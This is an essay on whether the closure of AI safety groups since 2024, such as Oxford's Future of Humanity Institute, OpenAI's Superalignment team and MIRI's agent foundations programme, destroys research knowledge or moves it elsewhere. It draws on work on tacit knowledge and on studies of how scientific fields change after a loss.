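# Do closures of AI safety groups destroy knowledge or redistribute it?

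## Which groups have closed, and what kinds of knowledge they held

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. University institutes, nonprofits and teams inside AI companies do this work, and several of them have closed since 2024. A closure here means that a research group stops working as a unit, because an institute shuts, a company dissolves a team, or an organisation drops one of its research programmes. Some people in the field think closures lose expertise that the field cannot get back, while others think that departing researchers, papers and forum posts carry most of it forward.

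On Friday 17 May 2024, news broke that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had dissolved a safety team named Superalignment. If the team had stopped work that afternoon, then on Monday its papers would still have been online, its files would still have been on the company's servers, and its members would still have remembered what they had learned. Whether the closure would have left some work that nobody could do any longer depends on where the team kept its knowledge, and partly on how the team ended.

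### Six cases since 2024

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of very capable AI. FHI closed entirely on 16 April 2024, according to its closing notice. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the last staff contracts in late 2023. No successor body took over its work as a whole.

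OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, but the company continued. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, a former OpenAI researcher told Goldman (2024) that some members had left the company and others had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

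The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, ended its agent foundations programme but kept operating. The programme's team did mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and concepts are, to help solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (14 June 2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was progressing. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

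OpenAI has since broken up two more groups, and perhaps a third. The AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would disband (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would pass to a new team named Mission Alignment.

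OpenAI also disbanded that team and transferred its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Çıtak (2026) covered the news on 12 February 2026 in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Any project that Brundage had handed over lost its team again within about sixteen months. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes Mission Alignment's job as largely communicating the company's mission to staff and the public, so its closure probably put less research knowledge at risk than the end of Superalignment did.

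It is disputed whether OpenAI has closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denied this on 18 August. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for the first version of its story and reported that the only change was that the team's head had left that post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on the same day. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle cyber and biological risks, but they disagree about whether those specialists still make up one team.

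| Date | Group | What happened | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | The institute shut | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 17 May 2024 (reported) | Superalignment, OpenAI | The company dissolved the team | Goldman and Kahn |
| End of June 2024 | Agent foundations, MIRI | The nonprofit dropped the programme | MIRI |
| 23 October 2024 (announced) | AGI Readiness, OpenAI | The company spread the staff among other teams | Meyer |
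| February 2026 (reported) | Mission Alignment, OpenAI | The company moved seven staff to other teams | Çıtak |
| End of July 2026 (reported) | Preparedness, OpenAI | **Disputed:** OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | TNW |

The list is incomplete. Axios noted in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that Google and Meta have also dispersed the members of safety and responsibility teams.

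Some of the damage from a closure can also come before its official date, so a comparison of the month before with the month after would miss it. OpenAI told reporters in May 2024 that it had begun merging Superalignment's work into other teams "weeks ago". FHI could not hire for more than three years. At MIRI, the decision took up much of the researchers' time before anyone left. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that dealing with the decision, and later looking for grants and jobs, had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year.

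### Where a group keeps what it knows

Suppose six researchers spend two years looking for ways to train an AI model to admit its own mistakes. They try ten methods. Two work, and the team knows why each of the other eight failed. The failures may be as useful as the successes to the next group that takes up the problem, because that group can avoid repeating them.

If a group tries ten methods and two work, the two successes go into a paper. The eight failures may get a line in an appendix, or nothing, since a method that did not work seldom makes a paper by itself. Closure threatens published work least. FHI's closing notice lists seven books and dozens of papers, and links to archived copies of its old website. FHI also left a partial record of its mistakes. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an oral history written for the closure, has sections on what the staff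 did well, where they failed, and what to consider before starting another such institute. Sandberg warned that the account was neither unbiased nor complete. In a comment on MIRI's announcement, one reader asked for a similar postmortem on the agent foundations work.

Besides its paper, the imagined team has unpublished documents and code, such as training scripts, tables of results and internal memos. These cover all ten methods, with a score for each. AGI Readiness also had unpublished material. Brundage had advised OpenAI's executives and board on gaps in the company's readiness, and when he left he still hoped to publish a paper on a framework for describing levels of AI capability. A company that dissolves a team keeps its files, and colleagues who stay can in principle read them, but those who leave generally cannot take them. When a whole institute shuts, the files may survive with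 nobody responsible for them.

Individual researchers also carry knowledge in their heads. For example, methods four and seven might get the same poor score, but one researcher may remember that method four failed because of an error in the test data and is worth retrying, while method seven had a flaw that could not be fixed. A colleague may have watched so many training runs that she can tell early when one is going wrong, even though she cannot explain how.

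Both are examples of tacit knowledge, which is what people can do or judge but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Codified knowledge is what someone has written down in a form others can use, such as papers, code, data or posts. A results file full of abbreviations that only its author understands is therefore hardly codified. Some tacit knowledge can be codified before it is lost. An hour's interview before the researcher leaves would capture his memory of method four, though the same hour might get very little out of his colleague.

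The last place is easy to overlook because no single person holds the knowledge there. Over two years the six have learned who knows what, whose doubts to take seriously and how to talk about the problem in shorthand. If one of them proposes an eleventh method, another can point out that it is method four under a different name. If those two worked for different employers, the first might spend a month on the idea without the second ever hearing of it. These shared habits and understandings, which make particular people more productive together than apart, are called team-specific capital.

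FHI's staff seem to have had a good deal of unpublished knowledge. In a photo caption, Sandberg called the whiteboards in one seminar room "the shared brains of FHI". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a central room ringed with whiteboards, where staff sketched possible solutions to AI safety. One researcher there was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had found one, until somebody, perhaps the researcher himself, spotted the flaw. Whatever the people in the room learned from the failed attempt had no obvious place in a journal.

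Each kind of ending affects these stores differently. When an institute closes, its publications remain but its people scatter. When a company dissolves a team, the files and some of the staff remain, but the working relations may be lost even if nobody resigns, because the members now work in different departments under different managers. Researchers in a dropped programme can in principle leave together and keep their working relations, if they find somewhere to continue as a group. In June 2024 it was uncertain whether MIRI's researchers would do so. A commenter helping them look for a new sponsor wrote that the team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda.

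### What would count as irreplaceable

People who lament a closure often call the lost expertise irreplaceable, but that claim can be tested only if the word has a strict meaning. Knowledge is irreplaceable if nobody still holds it and no one could re-create it in time for it to be useful. An investigator can check the first condition by asking former members and searching the files. Checking the second requires estimating the time, money and skill needed to re-create the knowledge, then comparing that time with how long the knowledge would remain useful.

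After a closure, knowledge can survive, be lost until someone recovers it with effort, or be lost for good. In the imagined team, the two successful methods survive in the paper. The truth about method four also survives, as long as the researcher who remembers it still answers email. If he has forgotten, the next group can run the experiment again, which would take one person perhaps five weeks. The ability to spot a failing training run might take two years to develop again, so it is lost to a group that needs it within six months and can't find anyone who has it.

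The value of *T* depends on what a person believes about the future of AI. OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023 with the goal of solving the alignment problem in four years, so about three remained when the team closed. Anyone who took that schedule seriously would have to count knowledge that needed four years to rebuild as lost, while someone who expected the problem to stay open for decades could count it as delayed. A short deadline can also make a closure look less harmful. If MIRI's leaders were right that agent foundations would not produce results in time even with the team intact, then breaking up the team did little practical harm, however long its expertise would take to rebuild.

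Whether knowledge is lost also depends on who loses access to it. When Leike moved to the rival company Anthropic, OpenAI lost what he knew, but the field did not. If a dissolved team leaves files on its employer's servers, the company still has them, so their contents are not strictly irreplaceable. But a researcher elsewhere who wants to know which of the team's experiments failed has to repeat them.

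The two views of closures can agree on what kinds of knowledge exist and which are fragile. They can both accept that Bostrom's books outlasted FHI and that some of the arguments made at its whiteboards were lost. According to FHI's closing notice, its alumni are continuing the research at Oxford and elsewhere, and its topics are thriving in AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who once ran its programme for young researchers, told Ough that the world had "lost somewhere special". These statements can both be true, because the notice describes people and topics, while Cotton-Barratt was talking about a place where they came together.

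The disagreement is about how much of a group's knowledge was in its papers, how much of the rest its former members still pass on, and how much work it would take to rebuild what is lost. In the case of the imagined team, the next group would spend forty weeks of one researcher's time if it repeated all eight failed experiments at five weeks each, but five weeks if its members asked around first and repeated just one.

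## The case that closures destroy knowledge that cannot be replaced

Asking around works only while somebody still has the answer and can put it into words. People who think closures destroy knowledge doubt that a later group can count on either. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the skill in research is tacit.
2. People acquire tacit skill mainly by working with someone who already has it.
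3. A closure stops the members of a group from working together.
4. In a small, young field, few people outside the group have the same skill.
5. Some of the skill therefore ends with the group.

How much a closure matters depends heavily on the size of the field. If one of two hundred laboratories that know how to run an experiment shuts, a student can still learn it at the other 199. If only two groups know how and one shuts, the student has one place left and may not get in.

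The conclusion also depends on what former members do after a closure. They all still have their own skills when the group closes, and those skills disappear only if the members stop using them or leave the field before teaching anyone else.

### What people say when a group closes

People who write about AI safety closures more often assert that knowledge has been lost than argue it at length, and some of their strongest complaints are about other things. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, much of the criticism was about the company's priorities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, and quoted Leike's remark that the team had been "struggling for compute". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers.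 Besides Sutskever and Leike, the magazine named eight who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo was complaining about the loss of people, which would also be a loss of knowledge if they had skills that nobody else shared and that they no longer used.

Some remarks on the end of FHI come closer to this argument. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in a blog post that quotes Sandberg, called the institute "a uniquely powerful and creative research environment". If it was unique, no other group could supply quite the same training. But Häggström also hoped that the minds and ideas FHI had fostered would flourish at the institutes it had helped to inspire. Sandberg, who had worked at FHI since 2006, had just handed in his work laptop when he wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), "A part of my extended mind was removed." He was alluding to the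 philosophical idea that the notes and devices a person thinks with are part of that person's mind.

Häggström's post also reproduces a passage from FHI's history that is better evidence than either remark. Sandberg explains there that the freeze on hiring and fundraising made FHI lose lead researchers, and especially junior researchers, over time. If tacit skill passes from senior to junior colleagues as they work together, FHI had lost much of its ability to pass that skill on well before April 2024. Sandberg wrote that the juniors had "gone on to great things", so he did not think their own skills had gone to waste.

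TNW wrote in its report on OpenAI's Preparedness team that "no single team now holds the whole picture" of catastrophic risk. That worry is reasonable for any group that a company divides by subject, whatever happened to this one. Specialists in biological risk and cyber risk may each keep everything they knew while nobody compares their findings. TNW also saw a benefit in such a split, since it puts the people who analyse risks next to the engineers who build the systems.

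The argument that former members could not simply pass on their knowledge after a closure relies on older work about how scientists learn their craft.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with ordinary skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it, and she may ride perfectly well even with a wrong theory of it.

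Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball and subsidiary awareness of the bat, whose feel he relies on. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Skilled performance depends on keeping the subsidiary details in the background, so an expert may be badly placed to describe them. A coach can study the movements separately, which may help in training, but a pupil who has learned each one still has to find the knack of combining them.

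Polanyi thought the same was true of intellectual skills. Lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insect specimens. Polanyi also counted the hunches and informed guesses of scientific discovery as tacit, according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction to his thought.

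The premise that people learn such skills by working together also comes from Polanyi. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he wrote that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, including some the master himself is unaware of. The master cannot write those rules down, so a manual cannot replace the apprenticeship if it stops.

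Polanyi cited some experimental evidence that people can act on knowledge they cannot report. In one study he described, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they picked the wrong ones. Experiments with syllables cannot show how much of a scientist's skill consists of such knowledge.

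### Seven laboratories and one laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in working laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how physicists learned to build the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the North American laboratories the technique had come from.

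The laser suited his purpose because anyone could see whether a laboratory's laser worked, and so whether the laboratory had learned the technique. The equipment was also cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and a person who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Apart from the Canadian originators, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved somebody moving for an extended period. A single visit was often not enough, and physicists who went home and failed then telephoned or visited again.

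In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins later gave an example of what a physicist could learn from a visit. The circuit diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. A physicist who has only the diagram naturally puts this heavy object on the bench. The lead to the electrode is then so long that its inductance, which slows the surge of current, stops the laser from working. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

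In other cases the people with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory owed its success to the inductance of its transformer, which physicists at the time thought insignificant. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Builders could also worry about details that did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

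Collins also found that people who had not built the laser could not teach others to build it. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. When a company dissolves a team and hands its files to other staff, those staff are in the same position. They can pass on the documents, but if Collins was right, they cannot pass on the skill until they have done the work themselves.

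The study is limited as evidence about closures because none of the source laboratories shut. Collins could observe knowledge spreading slowly, but not being lost. He acknowledged that a new, experimental field was probably unusually favourable to his thesis. The laboratories also competed with one another, so some of what looked like tacit knowledge was knowledge they preferred to keep secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

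Collins's work also suggests two very different answers to how long rebuilding lost knowledge might take. In a footnote to the 1974 paper, Collins remarked that a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced type of TEA laser. If the Canadian group had closed before it told anyone, physicists might still have had that laser within months. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reported a much longer delay. Russian physicists had measured sapphire's quality factor, or how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates, some twenty years before Western groups managed to repeat the measurement in the summer of 1999. Collins attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

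### What alignment researchers might lose

Alignment research mostly happens on computers, which makes some of its knowledge easier to pass on. A programmer can copy a training script exactly, and a working script is a much fuller record than a circuit diagram. Tacit knowledge is more likely to be about which problem to work on, when to give up, and why an earlier attempt failed.

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems "research taste". *Research Taste*, a page on LessWrong, a forum used by alignment researchers, defines it as the intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. In *My Research Process*, alignment researcher Neel Nanda lists a fast, gut-level feeling among the ingredients of research taste. This is close to Polanyi's account of medical diagnosis. Suppose a junior researcher brings an experienced colleague a new project idea every week for a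 year, and each time hears whether the colleague would pursue it. By the end, the junior researcher can probably guess the answer, though neither of them could write out the rule.

Reasons for abandoning an approach are also easy to lose. MIRI gave a general reason, about time, for ending its agent foundations programme. Someone who resumed the work would need to know which approaches had stalled, what had stopped them, and whether the researchers thought the obstacles were permanent. A researcher may drop an idea after many small setbacks and, a few years later, remember the decision more clearly than what led to it.

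Alignment also has no equivalent of a working laser to show whether a group has acquired the skill. A physicist whose laser failed knew he still had something to learn and phoned for help. A new alignment group with poor judgement could spend years publishing papers on an unpromising problem without realising that it needed help. The case that closures do lasting harm is therefore stronger for alignment than it was for lasers.

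It also makes the value of what was lost harder to establish, because nobody can easily show that the closed group's judgement was good. Polanyi thought apprentices have to trust their masters to some extent uncritically, and people who learn that way can pick up a master's mistakes along with his skill. If a group's shared sense of what was promising was wrong, the field may be better off without it.

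The argument also depends on who holds the tacit knowledge. In a 2010 book reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins argued that an important part of such knowledge belongs to a society and not to its individual members, who draw on it as long as they take part. If that society is the whole field of AI safety, a researcher who moves between companies stays inside it and loses little. The argument that closures destroy knowledge is strongest if a single institute or team can have tacit knowledge of its own.

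### Papers that newcomers struggle to read

Publications survive a closure, but they may be hard to learn from. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) argued that researchers routinely explain their results badly, so every newcomer must spend extra effort to understand them. The essay called this effort research debt, comparing it to the debt that programmers take on when they write code in a hurry.

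The debt grows with the number of readers, since an author explains an idea once but every reader has to understand it separately. In Olah and Carter's formula, if *N* people try to follow one another's work, each spends roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and *b* is the effort of understanding one other person's. Extra work on an explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*, which saves more effort in a larger group.

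Suppose ten newcomers each need two weeks to understand a badly written paper, for twenty weeks in total. If the author spent three weeks writing a clear explanation, and each newcomer then needed only half a week, the total would fall to eight weeks. After a closure, the author may have a job where nobody will pay for those three weeks.

Olah and Carter added that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than they have shared, often because journals would not publish the improvements. While a group exists, outsiders can write to it and ask about these improvements. They also thought that a good explanation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so people who know the subject less well cannot write it. If the experts move to other topics, their papers may stay as obscure as they were when the group closed.

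But groups that stay open also accumulate research debt, which makes knowledge hard to acquire but not irreplaceable. Olah and Carter attributed the debt mostly to a lack of jobs and recognition for people who want to explain research. A funder could remedy that by paying a former member to write the missing explanation.

### Whether former members can teach it or write it down

A sceptic can accept everything Polanyi and Collins said about tacit skill and still deny that closures destroy it, because anyone who has the skill can teach it to others. Collins's evidence supports this, since physicists learned to build the laser once they had access to somebody who had built one. If six members of a closed team join six different laboratories, six laboratories have a possible teacher instead of one.

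Former members of a closed group may have little time to teach others what they know. The British defence laboratory in Collins's study helped most of the other laboratories, but it became harder to reach as enquiries became a burden. One of the laser's inventors said that his development programme had stopped for a year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. New employers may also object to their staff helping competitors. One physicist said to Collins that he had always told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Former members can also lose skills they no longer practise, which is a familiar worry in nuclear weapons design. Economists have measured losses when teams of inventors break up.

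These replies show that a skill can become scarce after a closure, but not that it becomes irreplaceable. Most people from the groups that have closed since 2024 are presumably still working, so it would be hard to establish that none of them can still teach a particular skill.

Another doubt concerns the word "tacit", because knowledge that people say cannot be put into words has often just not been put into words yet. *The explicit dimension* (Grandinetti, 2014) separates unconscious knowledge from consciously developed knowledge, and argues that only conscious knowledge can properly be called tacit or explicit. Polanyi's examples include both kinds. Once the people in the syllable experiments knew which syllables came before a shock, they could recognise them easily. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so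 they could not have described it to an interviewer.

Much of what the laser builders knew was easy to say once somebody had noticed it, such as the need to keep the capacitor close to the electrode. By 1974 one article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

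Alignment researchers have also tried to write down their judgement. The LessWrong page on research taste lists a research journal, an account of one researcher's methodology and a set of tips for experiments. *Scaling tacit knowledge*, a post on the blog Nintil, says that explanations alone cannot teach expertise but suggests that a large library of examples with their context could speed up learning. It presents this as a hypothesis with only indirect evidence. Recordings of the meetings at which an alignment team decided which experiments to drop might serve as such a library.

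A group that is about to close could therefore save a good deal of its knowledge if it had the time and somebody asked the right questions. But the builders of the laser with the unusual transformer could not have told an interviewer why it worked, because they did not know. The reason emerged when an experienced builder from elsewhere looked at their machine. Similarly, an alignment researcher may discover what she knows only when a later group describes its failed experiment to her. Her notes from her last week would not contain that knowledge, so the later group would have to find her and ask.

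## The case that closures mostly move knowledge elsewhere

In a field as small as AI safety, finding her may take one email. People who think closures mostly redistribute knowledge reason from how the field works:

1. Researchers who lose their group usually stay in the field.
2. The field is small and its members know one another, so anyone who needs an answer can find out who has it.
3. Members of the field post much of their thinking in public early.
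4. The end of an organisation is therefore rarely the end of its ideas.

This view is compatible with much research skill being tacit, because people take tacit skill with them when they move. If five of the six researchers in the imagined team join other safety groups and the sixth joins a bank, the field keeps most of the team, and a newcomer who meets any of the five can get an introduction to the rest.

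But the premises are only usually true, and some people know things their colleagues do not. If the researcher at the bank was the only one who could tell early that a training run was failing, the field has lost that skill unless she is willing to teach it outside work.

### The agent foundations researchers after MIRI

Some people go further and think a closure can help. One reader came round to this view in the comments under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. The reader had first thought that dropping the agent foundations team was a really bad move, and had written an unpublished open letter against it. In the letter, the reader argued that the research might prove critical, and that the field should keep it ready for when AI systems could help with it.

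After talking to the team, the reader decided that its members would be better off in an organization of their own, where they could raise money, control their budget and set their own agendas, "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". A MIRI staff member confirmed in the same thread that the leadership was not hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the research existed. Another commenter saw a financial advantage in the split, because MIRI was turning to political advocacy and funders who disliked its politics might still pay for the mathematics.

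Others were less cheerful. One commenter argued that MIRI had good reason to keep sponsoring such research, because the halt it wanted governments to impose on advanced AI development would be useful only if somebody used the extra time. The same commenter asked how the researchers would support themselves. The reader who had written the open letter was already trying to arrange a legal and financial sponsor for them, and thought this would probably work for most of the group.

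Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, when he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had no grant and had opened a page where readers could pay him directly. He still expected to continue working on agent foundations, because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to. His main question was when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe.

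Demski also hoped to work more openly. Highly secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from outside feedback. He planned to write more on public forums and had begun to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen. If he kept to that plan, the closure made some of his thinking easier for others to find.

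The team found a home at Resolution in the summer of 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group of five that included Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another member of the old MIRI team. The group planned to continue research in the spirit of that team and to hire experienced researchers before juniors. For background, Gillen referred readers to published work, including the papers in MIRI's 2017 research agenda.

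Resolution, the organisation they joined, was new. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, had founded a nonprofit named Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because another startup was already using the name Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an initial $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

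This is good evidence for the redistribution view. Two years after MIRI gave up the programme, at least two of its researchers were working together on it again, at an organisation with far more money than Demski's donation page could have raised. But two years is a long time for anyone who shared OpenAI's hope of solving alignment in four. The team also has less independence than the commenter wanted. Resolution focuses mainly on using AI to automate alignment research, and Gillen expected the team to disagree with the rest of the organisation about priorities at times. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so the team could need a new home if that funding ended.

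New groups can also take staff from existing ones. According to Resolution, its founders included the chief scientist of the UK institute and the head of research at Timaeus, and more researchers from both joined them. They brought their knowledge to Resolution, but the UK institute lost the people it had relied on.

Former members of a closed group can also teach outside any institution. In 2026 Demski was one of the mentors at AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar in the Czech Republic with thirty participants. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for a master-pupil system. They built an app where participants could offer to explain a topic, and concluded that participants learned mostly from each other, often at a whiteboard. A month later the participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10.

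A rating like that measures how much people feel they learned, and nobody tested whether they could now do the research. If Polanyi was right about apprenticeship, a month among fellow learners would at best get them started. AFFINE wants to add a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that supports research organisations. When it asked for money to prepare the next seminar, its core team proposed paying themselves minimum wage for two months.

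### What happened when eminent scientists died

A closure might also help by making room for people who had stayed away. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in medical research.

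The study started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for achievements such as large grants, many citations or early prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper these scientists published as senior author in their last five years, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to it in content. It ignored who had cited or worked with whom. Each cluster counted as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist.

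For comparison, the economists built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each of these papers came from the same journal and year as a dead scientist's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations, and the two senior authors were at most five years apart in age. The economists then compared the change in the subfields that lost a star with the change in the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as the general growth in the number of journals.

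"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" estimates how a star scientist's death changes the number of papers published in the star's subfield. The star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers there than they would have if the star had lived, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more.

Former co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields, so a large percentage fall in their output removes fewer papers than a small percentage rise in other authors' output adds. Suppose a subfield would have produced 100 papers if its star had lived, 11 by former co-authors and 89 by others. After the death, it produces about 9 by former co-authors and 97 by others. The total is roughly 5 percent higher, close to the study's estimate for all authors. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts exclude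 the star's own papers, which stopped.

Judged by citations, the outsiders' additional papers were unusually good. Outsiders published about 38 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent of their year, but no more in the least cited quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere.

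Azoulay and colleagues looked for what had kept these people out. Very few of the stars had formal power over grants or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. More outsiders entered when the star had been more eminent, so they had probably been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the star's own field.

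The study supports the claim that a field can recover from a loss, and even improve, but gives much less support to the claim that other people retain the lost knowledge. Growth was greatest among papers that did not cite the star's work. The people who had learned directly from the star, and were best placed to preserve that knowledge, published less on the subject. The results are also consistent with the view that the star's knowledge was irreplaceable and the field learned to do without it.

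Azoulay and colleagues also found that the outsiders' total output did not rise, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects.

### Why a closure differs from a death

A closure should destroy less of what individuals know than a scientist's death does, because most people who lose their jobs can still answer questions. But it may do more harm to what a team knows as a group, because it can separate all the members at once, while a death removes only one.

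Closures may also create less of an opening for outsiders when well-known researchers stay in the field. Leike went to a rival company after Superalignment ended, and the founders of MIRI's agent foundations programme remained prominent. Anyone deterred by their reputations from challenging them in 2023 had much the same reason to hesitate a year later.

Unlike a death, a closure is also often evidence about whether the subject is worth studying. When MIRI's leaders explained that they no longer expected agent foundations to produce results in time, they gave young mathematicians a reason to choose another topic. A simple comparison of a field before and after a closure would also be misleading, because an organisation is more likely to drop a programme that is already struggling and might have produced less anyway.

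The second premise of the redistribution argument, that everyone knows everyone, raises another difficulty. Outsiders tended to enter a subfield less often when its scientists worked mainly with one another or shared a narrow set of ideas. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but they were all in the same direction. The close ties that help insiders find former colleagues may also make it harder for strangers to join. If AI safety is as close-knit as the argument assumes, closures might keep knowledge moving among the same few people without attracting many new ones.

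The life sciences also have many possible entrants, with more than 200,000 faculty at US medical schools and academic medical centres in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields with a different structure, including those where people work alone or in very small groups. Agent foundations is such a field. Many machine learning researchers could move into more experimental safety work, so the comparison may be fairer for a team like Superalignment.

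### Knowledge that was not worth keeping

On a third view, closures do lose knowledge, but some of it may not have mattered. Every research field has unproductive approaches. If a group has spent years becoming expert in one, closing it loses that expertise but frees its members to do something more useful. The study of scientists' deaths offers some support, because the subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum.

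Progress in AI can also make a skill obsolete. AFFINE's organisers think AI models are becoming very good at well-specified problems, such as coding and technical mathematics, and expect people to remain better for longer at working out which questions to ask. If a model can prove difficult lemmas in an afternoon, little is lost when a team that was good at proving them dissolves, though losing the team's sense of which lemmas were worth proving might be serious.

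It is hard to know at the time which knowledge has lost its value. MIRI's leaders judged that agent foundations no longer deserved their support, and two years later Resolution judged that it deserved some. The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Gillen also thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and that slowing its development is generally more important. But he thinks it is still worth having some people work on the problem.

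Later events have also strengthened the argument in the commenter's unpublished open letter, which said that the field should have people ready because AI might one day help with this research. Gillen joined Resolution partly for the chance to use AI to speed up the team's work, though he was unsure how much it would help. Knowledge that looked like a poor investment in 2024 may have become a better one because the tools improved.

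### Who gets counted, and who does the counting

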